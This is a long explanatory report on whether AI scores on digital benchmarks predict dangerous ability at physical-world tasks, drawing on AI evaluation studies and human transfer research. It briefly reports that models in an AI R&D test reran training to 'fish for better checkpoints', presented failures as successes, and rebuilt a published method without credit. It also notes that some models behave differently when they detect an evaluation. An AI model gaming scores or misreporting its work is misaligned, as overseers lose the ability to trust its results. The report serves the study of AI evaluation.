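# Does skill on digital benchmarks predict dangerous capability in physical-world tasks?

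## What it would mean for a digital test to predict physical danger

Researchers use digital benchmarks to measure most of what AI systems can do. A digital benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers pose and score on a computer, such as mathematics problems, coding tasks or exam questions. Many of the harms that people fear from AI would require a physical-world task, meaning a task that succeeds only if matter moves or changes as intended, whether a robot, a person or a laboratory machine does the work. AI safety researchers have not settled how well scores on digital benchmarks can predict dangerous ability at physical-world tasks.

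AI's growing digital skill has made the question more urgent. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and its rival OpenAI released another later that day. The conjecture dates from the late 1970s and concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. The determinant can be found with a modest number of additions and multiplications, but for the similar-looking permanent, the number needed grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. The next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs came with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Also on 23 November, three computer scientists posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem open for decades, and wrote that an AI model had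 generated the main ideas.

The same has happened in programming. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own code in September 2026, according to the company's prospectus for its stock market listing. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the prospectus does not define a "contribution". It could be a single line or a whole set of changes, so the figure is better evidence of the trend than of the exact amount of work.

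A computer can check whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests, so an AI system can try, fail and try again thousands of times using little time or material. In a physical-world task, a failed attempt uses up time and materials, and someone usually has to reset the room before the next attempt.

This is one reason why researchers test physical tasks separately, and far less often. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, gathered 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, for AI agents, which are models that act in a loop of observing and responding. Only two of the benchmarks covered physical work, and their 490 tasks made up less than 0.7% of the total. That share is only a rough guide, because the study focused on digital agents and left out much of robotics. Wang and colleagues attribute the general pattern to convenience,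 since benchmark designers favour work that is easy to describe in words and check automatically. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, report that they could not run large numbers of trials on their physical robot because each attempt had to finish before the next could start.

Whether existing digital scores can stand in for slow, scarce physical tests depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric for scoring the task. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. The task may represent the phenomenon poorly, and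 the metric may score the task poorly. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not show that a model can handle large numbers.

That gap is between one piece of mathematics and another. The gap between an exam and physical work is much greater, and few benchmarks try to cover it. Fewer than 10% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed use complete real-world tasks, and one of their examples of such a task, writing a correct database query, is done entirely on a computer. The designers of mathematics exams never offered them as measures of skill with a robot arm or a pipette, so anyone who uses them that way has to supply evidence for the connection.

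### How digital skill reaches the physical world

A model could use its digital skill to affect the physical world by controlling a machine, advising a person, or arranging for other people or automated facilities to act. Each route requires different abilities and has different obstacles, so a benchmark that is informative about one might be nearly useless for another.

A model that drives a machine has to turn what it perceives into movement. How hard this is depends on the control interface, the means by which the model commands the robot. At the lowest level, the model sets the force of each motor, moment by moment. It can also write a control program, or train a separate controller by trial and error. At the highest level, it gives short instructions, sometimes in ordinary language, to a controller that another team has already trained, which works out the joint movements. Berman and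 colleagues tested language models across this whole range and found that the interface and the robot's body mattered as much as the choice of model. Skill at coding is plainly relevant to writing a control program, but much less obviously relevant to choosing motor forces from a stream of camera images.

When a model advises a person, the person does the physical work and observes the results. The model may explain a procedure, answer questions or help work out why an attempt failed. The worry is greatest in biology and chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that models can produce laboratory instructions and help with troubleshooting, but that practical barriers to making weapons leave the effect on real-world risk very uncertain, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026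 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*. One such barrier is the need for tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people usually gain through practice or from other practitioners.

The relevant measure on the advice route is uplift, the improvement in people's performance caused by access to an AI system, compared with people who lack it. Uplift can be small even when the model's exam score is excellent. If a search engine or a textbook would have given the same answer, or if the person understood the answer but failed to carry it out, the model has added nothing. Uplift can also be large when the model's scores are middling, because the model may be very good at noticing the one mistake that a beginner keeps making.

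The standard way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI system, so that any difference in results beyond what chance would produce comes from the system rather than from differences between participants. In some trials, participants only write plans or answer questions at a computer. Others also include work in a wet lab, a laboratory where people or machines handle real biological or chemical materials. Only wet-lab trials have participants perform the physical task, and much of this debate relies on the few that exist.

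Researchers can use the same hardware to study both driving and advising. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which Anthropic employees who were not robotics experts tried to get a four-legged robot to carry out a series of tasks. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet. In a later phase, the model worked with the robot without human help. The earlier phase measured how much a team gains from the model, while the later one measured what the model can do by itself, and a good result in one does not guarantee a good result in the other.

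A model can also bring about a physical result by arranging for others to act. An AI agent with a web browser and a means of payment could hire a contractor, order goods, or send a job to a facility where machines run experiments. The model would need to plan, write persuasively, keep track of a project over days and recover when something goes wrong. These are all digital skills, and the model wouldn't need to handle objects or teach someone hands-on work, so it seems digital benchmarks should be most informative about this route. But the outcome also depends on how suppliers, contractors and facility staff respond to an order, including whether they check who is asking and why, and a benchmark that scores only the model doesn't measure their responses.

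### Ranking, level and threshold

A digital benchmark could "predict" physical danger in several senses. It might rank models correctly, so that the model with the higher score also does better at the physical task. We might be able to use its scores to estimate how well each model will do, for instance that it will succeed in 30% of attempts. Or we might be able to use them to identify when a model has crossed a threshold beyond which it is dangerous. Each sense is more demanding than the one before, and people often treat evidence for the weakest as evidence for the strongest.

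Suppose that four models take a digital test and then attempt a physical-world task many times. The table gives invented results for two scenarios.

| Model | Exam score | Physical success, world 1 | Physical success, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1% | 10% |
| B | 60 | 2% | 30% |
| C | 80 | 3% | 60% |
| D | 95 | 5% | 90% |

The exam puts the models in the right order in both worlds, so the rank correlation is 1 in each. If danger begins when a model succeeds in half of its attempts, all four models are far below that threshold in world 1, but C and D are above it in world 2. Someone who knows only the exam scores and that the exam ranks models perfectly cannot tell which world they live in.

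Getting from ranks to levels requires physical trials on at least some of the models. Suppose an evaluator in world 2 has run them on A and B. A straight line through those two results puts C at 50%, when the true figure is 60%. That would be a decent estimate for many purposes, but it is not much help for a safety decision because the threshold is also 50%, and the evaluator cannot tell which side of it C is on.

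Thresholds are harder to foresee in long tasks. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and the steps fail independently, a model that completes each step 80% of the time will complete the whole task about 11% of the time (0.8^10). At 90% per step it will complete the task about 35% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. The gain from 90% to 95% might look like routine progress on a benchmark of single steps, but it raises the success rate on the whole task by 25 percentage points. Real steps are seldom independent, and people can often retry a failed one, so these figures only illustrate how a steady improvement in one measure can appear as a jump in another.

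Setting the threshold also requires a threat model, which is a stated account of who could cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. A benchmark can't supply this. A threshold of 50% might suit a threat model with a single attacker who gets one chance. But if 100 people each make one independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Under that threat model, even model A in world 1 is a serious concern, even though the model and its exam score are the same.

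A test can also fail to rank models, most simply when it becomes too easy. Once every model gets nearly full marks, the scores no longer separate strong models from very strong ones. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, judge that many tasks in benchmarks of potentially dangerous biology have reached this point, though some difficult ones still distinguish between models.

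A digital score might predict physical performance because of transfer, the carrying over of a learned skill to other tasks. Near transfer is to similar tasks, as when a model that has learned to program websites also writes a decent control program for a robot. Far transfer is to very different tasks, as it would be if practice at proving theorems made a model better at judging how far a gripper is from a cup. But scores can also move together without transfer. If developers improve their models' mathematics and vision in the same year, mathematics scores and robot scores will both go up, and mathematics scores will appear to predict robot scores. That correlation may hold for years and then fail when a developer puts all its effort into mathematics.

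### False alarms and missed dangers

A digital test can overstate or understate physical danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to an "evaluation gap" and states that "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*).

A false alarm happens when a score suggests a physical danger that doesn't exist. The model may have been trained on the exam questions, a risk that Bean and colleagues associate with reusing old exams and datasets. Or it may have all the knowledge the exam tests, while the person it advises lacks the materials, practice or patience to use the advice.

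Missed danger is the opposite case, in which a model's score is reassuring but the model can cause harm in use. The cause can be as trivial as formatting. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a particular format, and a model that knows the answer can lose marks for getting the format wrong. A more serious cause is that evaluators tend to test a model by itself, whereas users give it tools. Berman and colleagues warn that testing a model in isolation will understate what it can do with a competent robot controller. A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* lists among the experts' findings that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Missed danger is a particular problem for rule-out tests,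 in which evaluators take a model's failure as showing that it lacks a dangerous capability, because a capable model can fail for any of these reasons.

How much each error matters depends partly on how common dangerous models are. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and an evaluator flags every model that scores above a certain threshold on a benchmark. If that flags 9 of the 10 dangerous models and 18 of the 90 harmless ones, two-thirds of the flagged models are harmless, and one dangerous model is missed. Lowering the threshold might catch that model but also flag more harmless ones, and raising it would do the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the evaluator needs a test whose scores track physical ability more closely.

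## Statistics of AI benchmarks and studies of transfer from maths training

AI models that do well on one digital benchmark usually do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. If a broad ability explains this pattern, it might extend to work with robots or in laboratories, and a mathematics score would then help predict dangerous capability in physical tasks. Some researchers look for such an ability in existing benchmark scores, while others train a model on mathematics alone and check what else improves.

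### A general factor in AI scores

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale the columns to give every benchmark the same average and spread, then calculate the correlation between each pair. If the correlations are all positive, one weighted sum of the scores can often summarise most of the variation in the table. Principal component analysis is a standard way to find this sum. The first principal component is the weighted sum that varies most from model to model when the overall size of the weights is fixed. When its weights are all positive, researchers often call it a general factor, meaning a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among test scores.

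They report the strength of the factor as a share of the variance, the total variation in the rescaled scores. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. With five benchmarks, the share is 84% if the correlation is 0.8 and still 20% if the benchmarks are unrelated, so it means little without the number of benchmarks.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied the method to 77 language models and eight tests, which covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and skill in several languages. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together for about 97%. They then used these components to forecast results on harder tests, in which a model had to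 act as an agent. Their equation has roughly this form:

log-odds of success ≈ α + β · S

Here S is the model's short list of component scores, and α and β are numbers that the researchers estimate separately for each new task. After fitting the equation to models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted the agent scores of the much stronger GPT-4. They predicted how high GPT-4 would score as well as how it would rank, which is some of the best evidence that simple tests can predict performance on complicated ones. But Ruan and colleagues could estimate α and β only because the weaker models had already taken the agent tests. They could not have estimated them for a robot task that no model had attempted.

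Ilić and Gignac (2023) found a similar pattern in a larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. Scores on the 12 tests all correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.73. Using factor analysis, a method related to principal component analysis, they found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with the 40–50% typical of intelligence tests in people. A group of mathematics questions correlated most strongly with this factor.

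Half of the models in Ilić and Gignac's wider pool were less than about five months old, so newer models outperforming older ones can't fully explain the pattern. But the models differed greatly in size, and they found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Part of the factor may just be that bigger models do better on all the tests. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac warn that such a narrow set may have inflated the result.

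The research group Epoch AI analysed a wider range of tests in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, again with positive weights throughout. Epoch AI also publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which at the time combined 39 benchmarks. The index uses a different method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). This method places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. Epoch AI can then convert a model's index into an expected score on any benchmark in the collection.

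Even after that conversion, equal steps on the index need not be equal steps in general ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the spacing of the scale comes from modelling assumptions, much as it does with IQ.

None of the tests named in these analyses is a physical-world task. The nearest ones in Epoch AI's collection include CadEval, in which a model designs solid objects in software, and the Factorio Learning Environment, in which it builds a factory inside a video game. Others have the model answer questions about videos or operate a desktop computer. The analyses therefore show that the factor is general across digital tests, but not how closely scores on a robot test would correlate with it.

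Even on digital tasks, a single overall score misses some differences between models. Epoch AI found a second component, of borderline statistical significance, that separated skill at long computer tasks from skill at vision and the hardest mathematics. It named the component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at one end, strong on the computer tasks and weaker on the rest than their general level would suggest. Two models with the same overall score can therefore differ in vision and in persistence on long tasks, and a robot controller may need both.

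### Why a shared rise over time proves little

Even if researchers added a robot test to the table, a high correlation would be weak evidence that mathematical skill carries over to robots. The invented scores below are for five successive models on a maths test and a robot test. Each gain is the improvement over the previous model.

| Model | Maths score | Maths gain | Robot score | Robot gain |
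|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | – | 5 | – |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | 15 | 7 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| 5 | 95 | 15 | 39 | 14 |

The two sets of scores correlate at about 0.96, and in a principal component analysis a "general factor" would account for 98% of their variance. However, the gains correlate at about −0.79, because the smallest improvement in maths came with the largest improvement on the robot.

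In this example, the 0.96 comes almost entirely from both columns going up. Any two things that rise steadily over the same years will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. The negative figure doesn't show that mathematics makes models worse with robots, because it is based on only four gains. Without the fifth model, every maths gain would be 20 and there would be no correlation to calculate. The last maths gain may also be small only because the score was nearing 100.

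Real benchmark tables have this problem too. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch AI cautions that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks whose results span many years. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher.

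In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tested whether benchmark scores still correlate after removing their shared rise over time. The sample was 19 models with scores on the same five digital benchmarks, and the first component initially accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component of these distances still accounted for 77% of the variance. So a model that is unusually good at one benchmark for its release date tends to be unusually good at the others, and the shared rise over time can't fully explain the correlation.

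This is the best reply to the shared-trend objection, but it doesn't establish transfer. Two models released in the same month can differ in size, computing budget and the amount of training data their developers bought. A richer developer may improve mathematics, coding and science separately, and all three scores will then be high for the release date. Krakauer also found signs that the general factor is weakening. Across four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained only four models, so the fall could be due to which models happened to have complete scores.

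Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same table. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The difference matters a great deal for physical danger, because in the deep world progress in mathematics would bring progress with robots even if nobody worked on robots. In the contingent world, forecasting robot skill mostly means forecasting how much developers will spend on robotics. Epoch AI regards the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

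### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

An experiment can distinguish between these explanations better than a table of scores. If researchers train a model only on mathematics and it improves at another skill, separate training in that skill cannot explain the gain.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning-tuned models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* Many that had improved at mathematics had not improved at other tasks, and some had become worse at them. The models differed in size, design and training data, but the training method seemed to matter most. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own solutions and receives a reward when the answer is correct. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently transferred more of their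 gains to other tasks.

To test this directly, Huan and colleagues trained separate copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate full, correct solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning from the final answers alone. They then tested each copy on 12 benchmarks, four each in mathematics, "other reasoning" and "general language". The "other reasoning" tests covered science, coding, planning and medicine, and the "general language" tests covered skills such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. The table gives the average percentage score in each group.

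| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| General language | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for reinforcement learning on the other reasoning tests, but the four scores they list average 51.0.)

The two trained copies scored within four points of each other in mathematics but 32 points apart on general language. Someone who saw only their mathematics scores would have expected them to be about equally useful. This is a serious problem for predicting one ability from another, because the relationship between them depended on how the model had learned mathematics, which a mathematics score does not show.

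The gains from reinforcement learning were uneven. About two-thirds of the total improvement in other reasoning came from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The coding score rose from 29.7 to 40.6, the medical score only from 37.6 to 40.2, and the instruction-following score barely changed, from 69.2 to 70.0. Qwen3-14B-Base had not previously been trained to answer users' requests, so some of the largest gains may have come from learning to give answers in the expected form.

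Part of the damage from imitation seems to have come from the model using a habit in the wrong setting. Huan and colleagues asked the models to write an email resigning from a job, and compared their word choices with those the original model would have favoured. The copy trained by reinforcement learning differed at 14 points, and the copy trained by imitation at 158. Many of those 158 were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which are useful when checking a calculation but not in a resignation email.

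The later conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* refines the explanation. In further experiments, the important factor was whether a model learned from its own attempts (on-policy training), with or without reinforcement learning. One plausible reason is that a model's own attempts are already close to its normal behaviour, so learning from them disturbs its other skills less.

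These results are good evidence that training on mathematics can improve other kinds of reasoning. But all 12 tests were in text, and transfer was patchy even among these. A physical task would also require transfer from words to camera images and movement, which the experiments did not test.

### Different fields, different speeds

If one ability drove progress in every field, we might expect them all to advance at a similar pace. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared fields using a measure called the time horizon. A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

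METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from driving data. In mathematics contests, science questions and software, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every two to six months. In tasks that required using a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing at a similar rate. One of these tests was OSWorld, whose creators examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three-quarters of them, often when the model's plan was sound. Inaccurate clicking may not be the only cause of the shorter horizons, since models lagged about as far behind on a test in which they could read the web page's underlying text.

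Self-driving was the only physical-world task in the main comparison, and it was the slowest to improve. METR used Tesla owners' reports of how far their cars went before the driver had to take over. It converted distance into time and multiplied by ln 2 (about 0.69), because a system that fails at a constant rate, on average once every 100 minutes, has a 50% chance of lasting 69 minutes. The resulting horizon doubled about every 20 months, while the horizon on one set of contest mathematics problems doubled about every three months. At those rates, the mathematics horizon grows about a hundredfold in the time the driving horizon takes to double.

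Both trends are roughly exponential, so on a logarithmic scale they would correlate almost perfectly despite this large difference in speed. A researcher could conclude from the correlation alone that progress in mathematics predicts progress in driving very well, yet be badly wrong within two years if they assumed that driving would keep pace with mathematics.

The driving figures also have weaknesses. Owners may turn the system on only where they expect it to work well, and METR thinks that Tesla's rival Waymo is probably far ahead. Tesla's driving software is also a different system from the language models that sat the mathematics tests. The comparison therefore shows that the two fields progressed at different rates, but it doesn't show how well any one model's mathematical skill would transfer to driving. METR's appendix also covers RLBench, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm,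 but METR leaves it out of the main results.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers software and last added a model in May 2026, warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because the tasks have become too easy. For other fields it still refers readers to the 2025 comparison, so the gaps between fields may have changed considerably since then. It also shows how much variation an average can hide within a single field. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On software tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Since a model's horizon doesn't predict which software tasks it will fail, it is unlikely to predict which physical tasks it will fail.

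### A test of inventing training methods

Skill at one kind of computer work can also fail to carry over to another that looks closely related. Leading models write most of the code at some AI companies, and designing a better way to train AI mostly involves writing code and running experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether models could also design better training methods.

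Epoch AI chose a recent training method that human researchers had published and that two strong models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen. In this method, an AI model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each of the two models had to invent a new method that improved on a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and no internet access.

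Neither model came close to the human result. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both nevertheless presented their work as a success in their write-ups.

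Two other projects had similar results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The company Prime Intellect ran a contest with a clear numerical target for AI agents and found large differences between models, but no agent produced a fundamentally new method.

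Given the mathematical proofs of November 2026, the contrast is more likely due to differences in feedback than to an inability of AI systems to have new ideas. Feedback is quick and exact for a proof but slow, expensive and subject to chance for a training run. The same weakness may therefore matter for laboratory work, although none of these projects tested that. Epoch AI also set a demanding standard by comparing the models with a human success, since many human research projects fail.

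Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and the human paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several poor results. Neither matched the original. Owen and Bye concluded from this that the models had trouble both coming up with good ideas and carrying them out.

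## Studies of transfer in people

Psychologists have studied transfer in people for more than a century, and two of their main findings seem to conflict. Training one mental skill rarely improves distant ones, yet people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others and to perform better at work. One would expect a model's mathematics score to be useless for judging its skill with a robot if one knew only the first finding, and quite a good guide if one knew only the second.

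### How far a trained skill spreads

Around 1900, many educators believed that hard subjects such as Latin strengthened the mind in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this idea on simpler skills. In one experiment, people practised judging the area of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses, they were much more accurate. They usually improved less on other shapes of similar size, and some people didn't improve at all. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves another only where the two share "identical elements", such as the habit of correcting for a tendency to guess too low. They tested only six people and had no untrained group for comparison, but later research has mostly supported the idea that transfer depends on overlap between tasks.

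Even when two problems overlap, people may not notice. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some students first read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting an army into small groups and sending them down different roads. When told that the story might help, 76% of these students found all or part of the solution, compared with 8% of students who had read no story.

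In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones, then tried the tumour problem after a short break. Of the 12 who received a hint, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who received none, three gave a full or partial solution, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of them had used the story. The groups were small, but the difference was very large. Almost everyone had the knowledge and could apply it, but without a hint most didn't realise it was relevant. According to the review *Transfer*, biology teachers know this problem well, because students often learn a concept and then fail to recognise it in a new setting. But Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who were stuck on a puzzle did use a related clue they came across later, even though nobody told them to.

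Most modern research on far transfer concerns cognitive training, in which people practise memory exercises, chess, music or video games, hoping to improve their thinking in general. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of earlier meta-analyses, or statistical summaries of many studies, covering 332 samples and 21,968 people. It measured each effect as the trained group's improvement minus the control group's, divided by the standard deviation of scores before training. On an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points, an effect of 0.12 would be slightly less than two points.

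Studies can overstate such effects because people who know they are being trained may try harder on the final test. A fair comparison therefore needs an "active" control group that also does something demanding. The published literature can overstate them too, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find a benefit. Sala and colleagues tried to correct for this bias statistically.

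| Estimate | Near transfer, from memory training | Far transfer, from all programmes |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Near transfer remained after both corrections, but far transfer disappeared. *Working memory training in typically developing children*, a separate analysis of 41 studies by Sala and Gobet, found that the benefit of memory training was proportional to the similarity between the training task and the test, much as Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted.

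There is some reason to doubt the figure of exactly zero. When the main test for publication bias gave no clear sign of a real effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose whichever corrected estimate was closest to zero. They acknowledge that this choice was partly arbitrary, though the uncorrected effect was already so small that other methods couldn't have changed the result much. Some of the underlying analyses are also disputed. *Near and far transfer* reanalysed Sala and Gobet's data on music lessons and found a significant benefit, partly because the original analysis had left out near-transfer results for the music groups but not the control groups.

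A more basic objection is that far transfer has no single effect size. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that averaging over very different kinds of transfer is misguided, and that researchers have never tested many of the important conditions. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, reply that whether the effect varies is an empirical question, and that results differed between far-transfer studies no more than chance would produce. Their reply is convincing for the programmes they covered, but those programmes were short, and a few weeks of memory exercises may be a poor guide to the effects of years of varied learning.

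Studies of schooling provide the best evidence that longer and broader training works differently. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets with more than 600,000 participants. It included only studies that could separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of able people to stay in school longer. Some compared people who had similar intelligence before they received different amounts of schooling. Others used changes in the school-leaving age, or compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. An extra year of education raised test scores by about one to five IQ points, depending on the method.

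Those gains may not all reflect a general improvement in thinking. In an earlier study of older Scottish people, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) found that education's effect was better explained by improvement in particular skills than by a higher general factor. Schools also teach vocabulary and arithmetic and get students used to taking tests, so some of the benefit may be near transfer from many subjects. Even then, a broad enough education can raise scores on tests that schools don't specifically teach.

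### Why test scores still predict performance at work

Employers have long used mental tests to choose staff, though psychologists have doubted far transfer for about as long. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, reviewed 85 years of research and put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. A short paper test therefore predicted performance about as well as a structured interview, and nearly as well as watching applicants do a sample of the work.

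Much of that figure comes from a correction. Employers can rate only the people they hired. If they hired those with high test scores, the remaining scores are bunched together, and the correlation among employees is lower than it would be among all applicants. The standard correction is

corrected r = U · r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

where r is the correlation among employees and U is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees. If r is 0.25 and U is 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.36.

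In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much for the narrower spread of scores among existing staff. Many of the studies had tested staff whom the employer had not chosen by test score, so their scores probably varied almost as much as those of applicants. Without the corrections they considered unjustified, the estimate fell to 0.31, below the 0.42 for structured interviews. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) objected that existing staff are a selected group too, so making no correction at all produces an estimate that is too low.

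If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.51 means that about 67% of people in the top half of the test are also in the top half at work. With a correlation of 0.31, it is about 60%, compared with 50% from guessing. Such a test is useful to an employer who hires thousands of people but a weak basis for judging any one of them.

The two findings are compatible because selecting able people is different from making people able. Suppose that 60% of a college's trainees who score in the top half on a maths test pass a practical exam, compared with 40% of those in the bottom half. If the college had admitted only the top half, its pass rate would have been 60% rather than 50%. Suppose instead that it admits everyone and coaches the bottom half until their maths scores match those of the top half. If the coaching improves only maths, 40% of them will still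 pass the practical exam, and the overall pass rate will still be 50%. The maths test will also no longer predict who passes.

The maths score was useful because it reflected something else, perhaps how quickly a person learns. Sala and colleagues explain that people who excel in several fields learn quickly in each one and do not carry skill from one to another. Coaching raises the score without changing that underlying trait. A college or an AI developer therefore can't use a correlation across people to predict what will happen when they train one skill.

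### From a maths exam to a laboratory bench

Barnett and Ceci divided the "distance" between two tasks into nine dimensions to clear up confusion over far transfer. Three describe what a person has learned and how researchers measure it, and six describe the change of setting. The table applies them to someone who is good at maths exams and starts work at a laboratory bench.

| Dimension | Maths exam | Bench work |
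|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | General rules for deriving an answer | Particular procedures, and judgement about when they are going wrong |
| Performance change | More correct answers | More careful and consistent handling |
| Memory demands | The question often shows which method to use | The worker has to notice which knowledge applies |
| Knowledge domain | Mathematics | Biology or chemistry |
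| Physical context | A desk | A laboratory |
| Temporal context | Minutes or hours | Days or weeks, perhaps long after the learning |
| Functional context | Getting a mark | Producing a material result |
| Social context | Alone | Often among experienced colleagues |
| Modality | Written symbols | Sight, touch and movement |

Digital benchmarks and physical-world tasks differ greatly on nearly every dimension of transfer. In Gick and Holyoak's study, only the knowledge domain changed, from warfare to medicine. The students stayed in the same room and worked on the same kind of written problem, yet most failed to solve the medical problem without a hint.

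The last row of the table matters most for physical danger, and researchers have studied it separately. During and after the Second World War, American military psychologists tested recruits on machines as well as on paper to find out who would make a good pilot. Edwin Fleishman used these tests to identify psychomotor abilities such as arm and hand steadiness, finger dexterity and coordination of several limbs. Scores on these abilities correlated only weakly with one another, so even being "good with their hands" covers several abilities.

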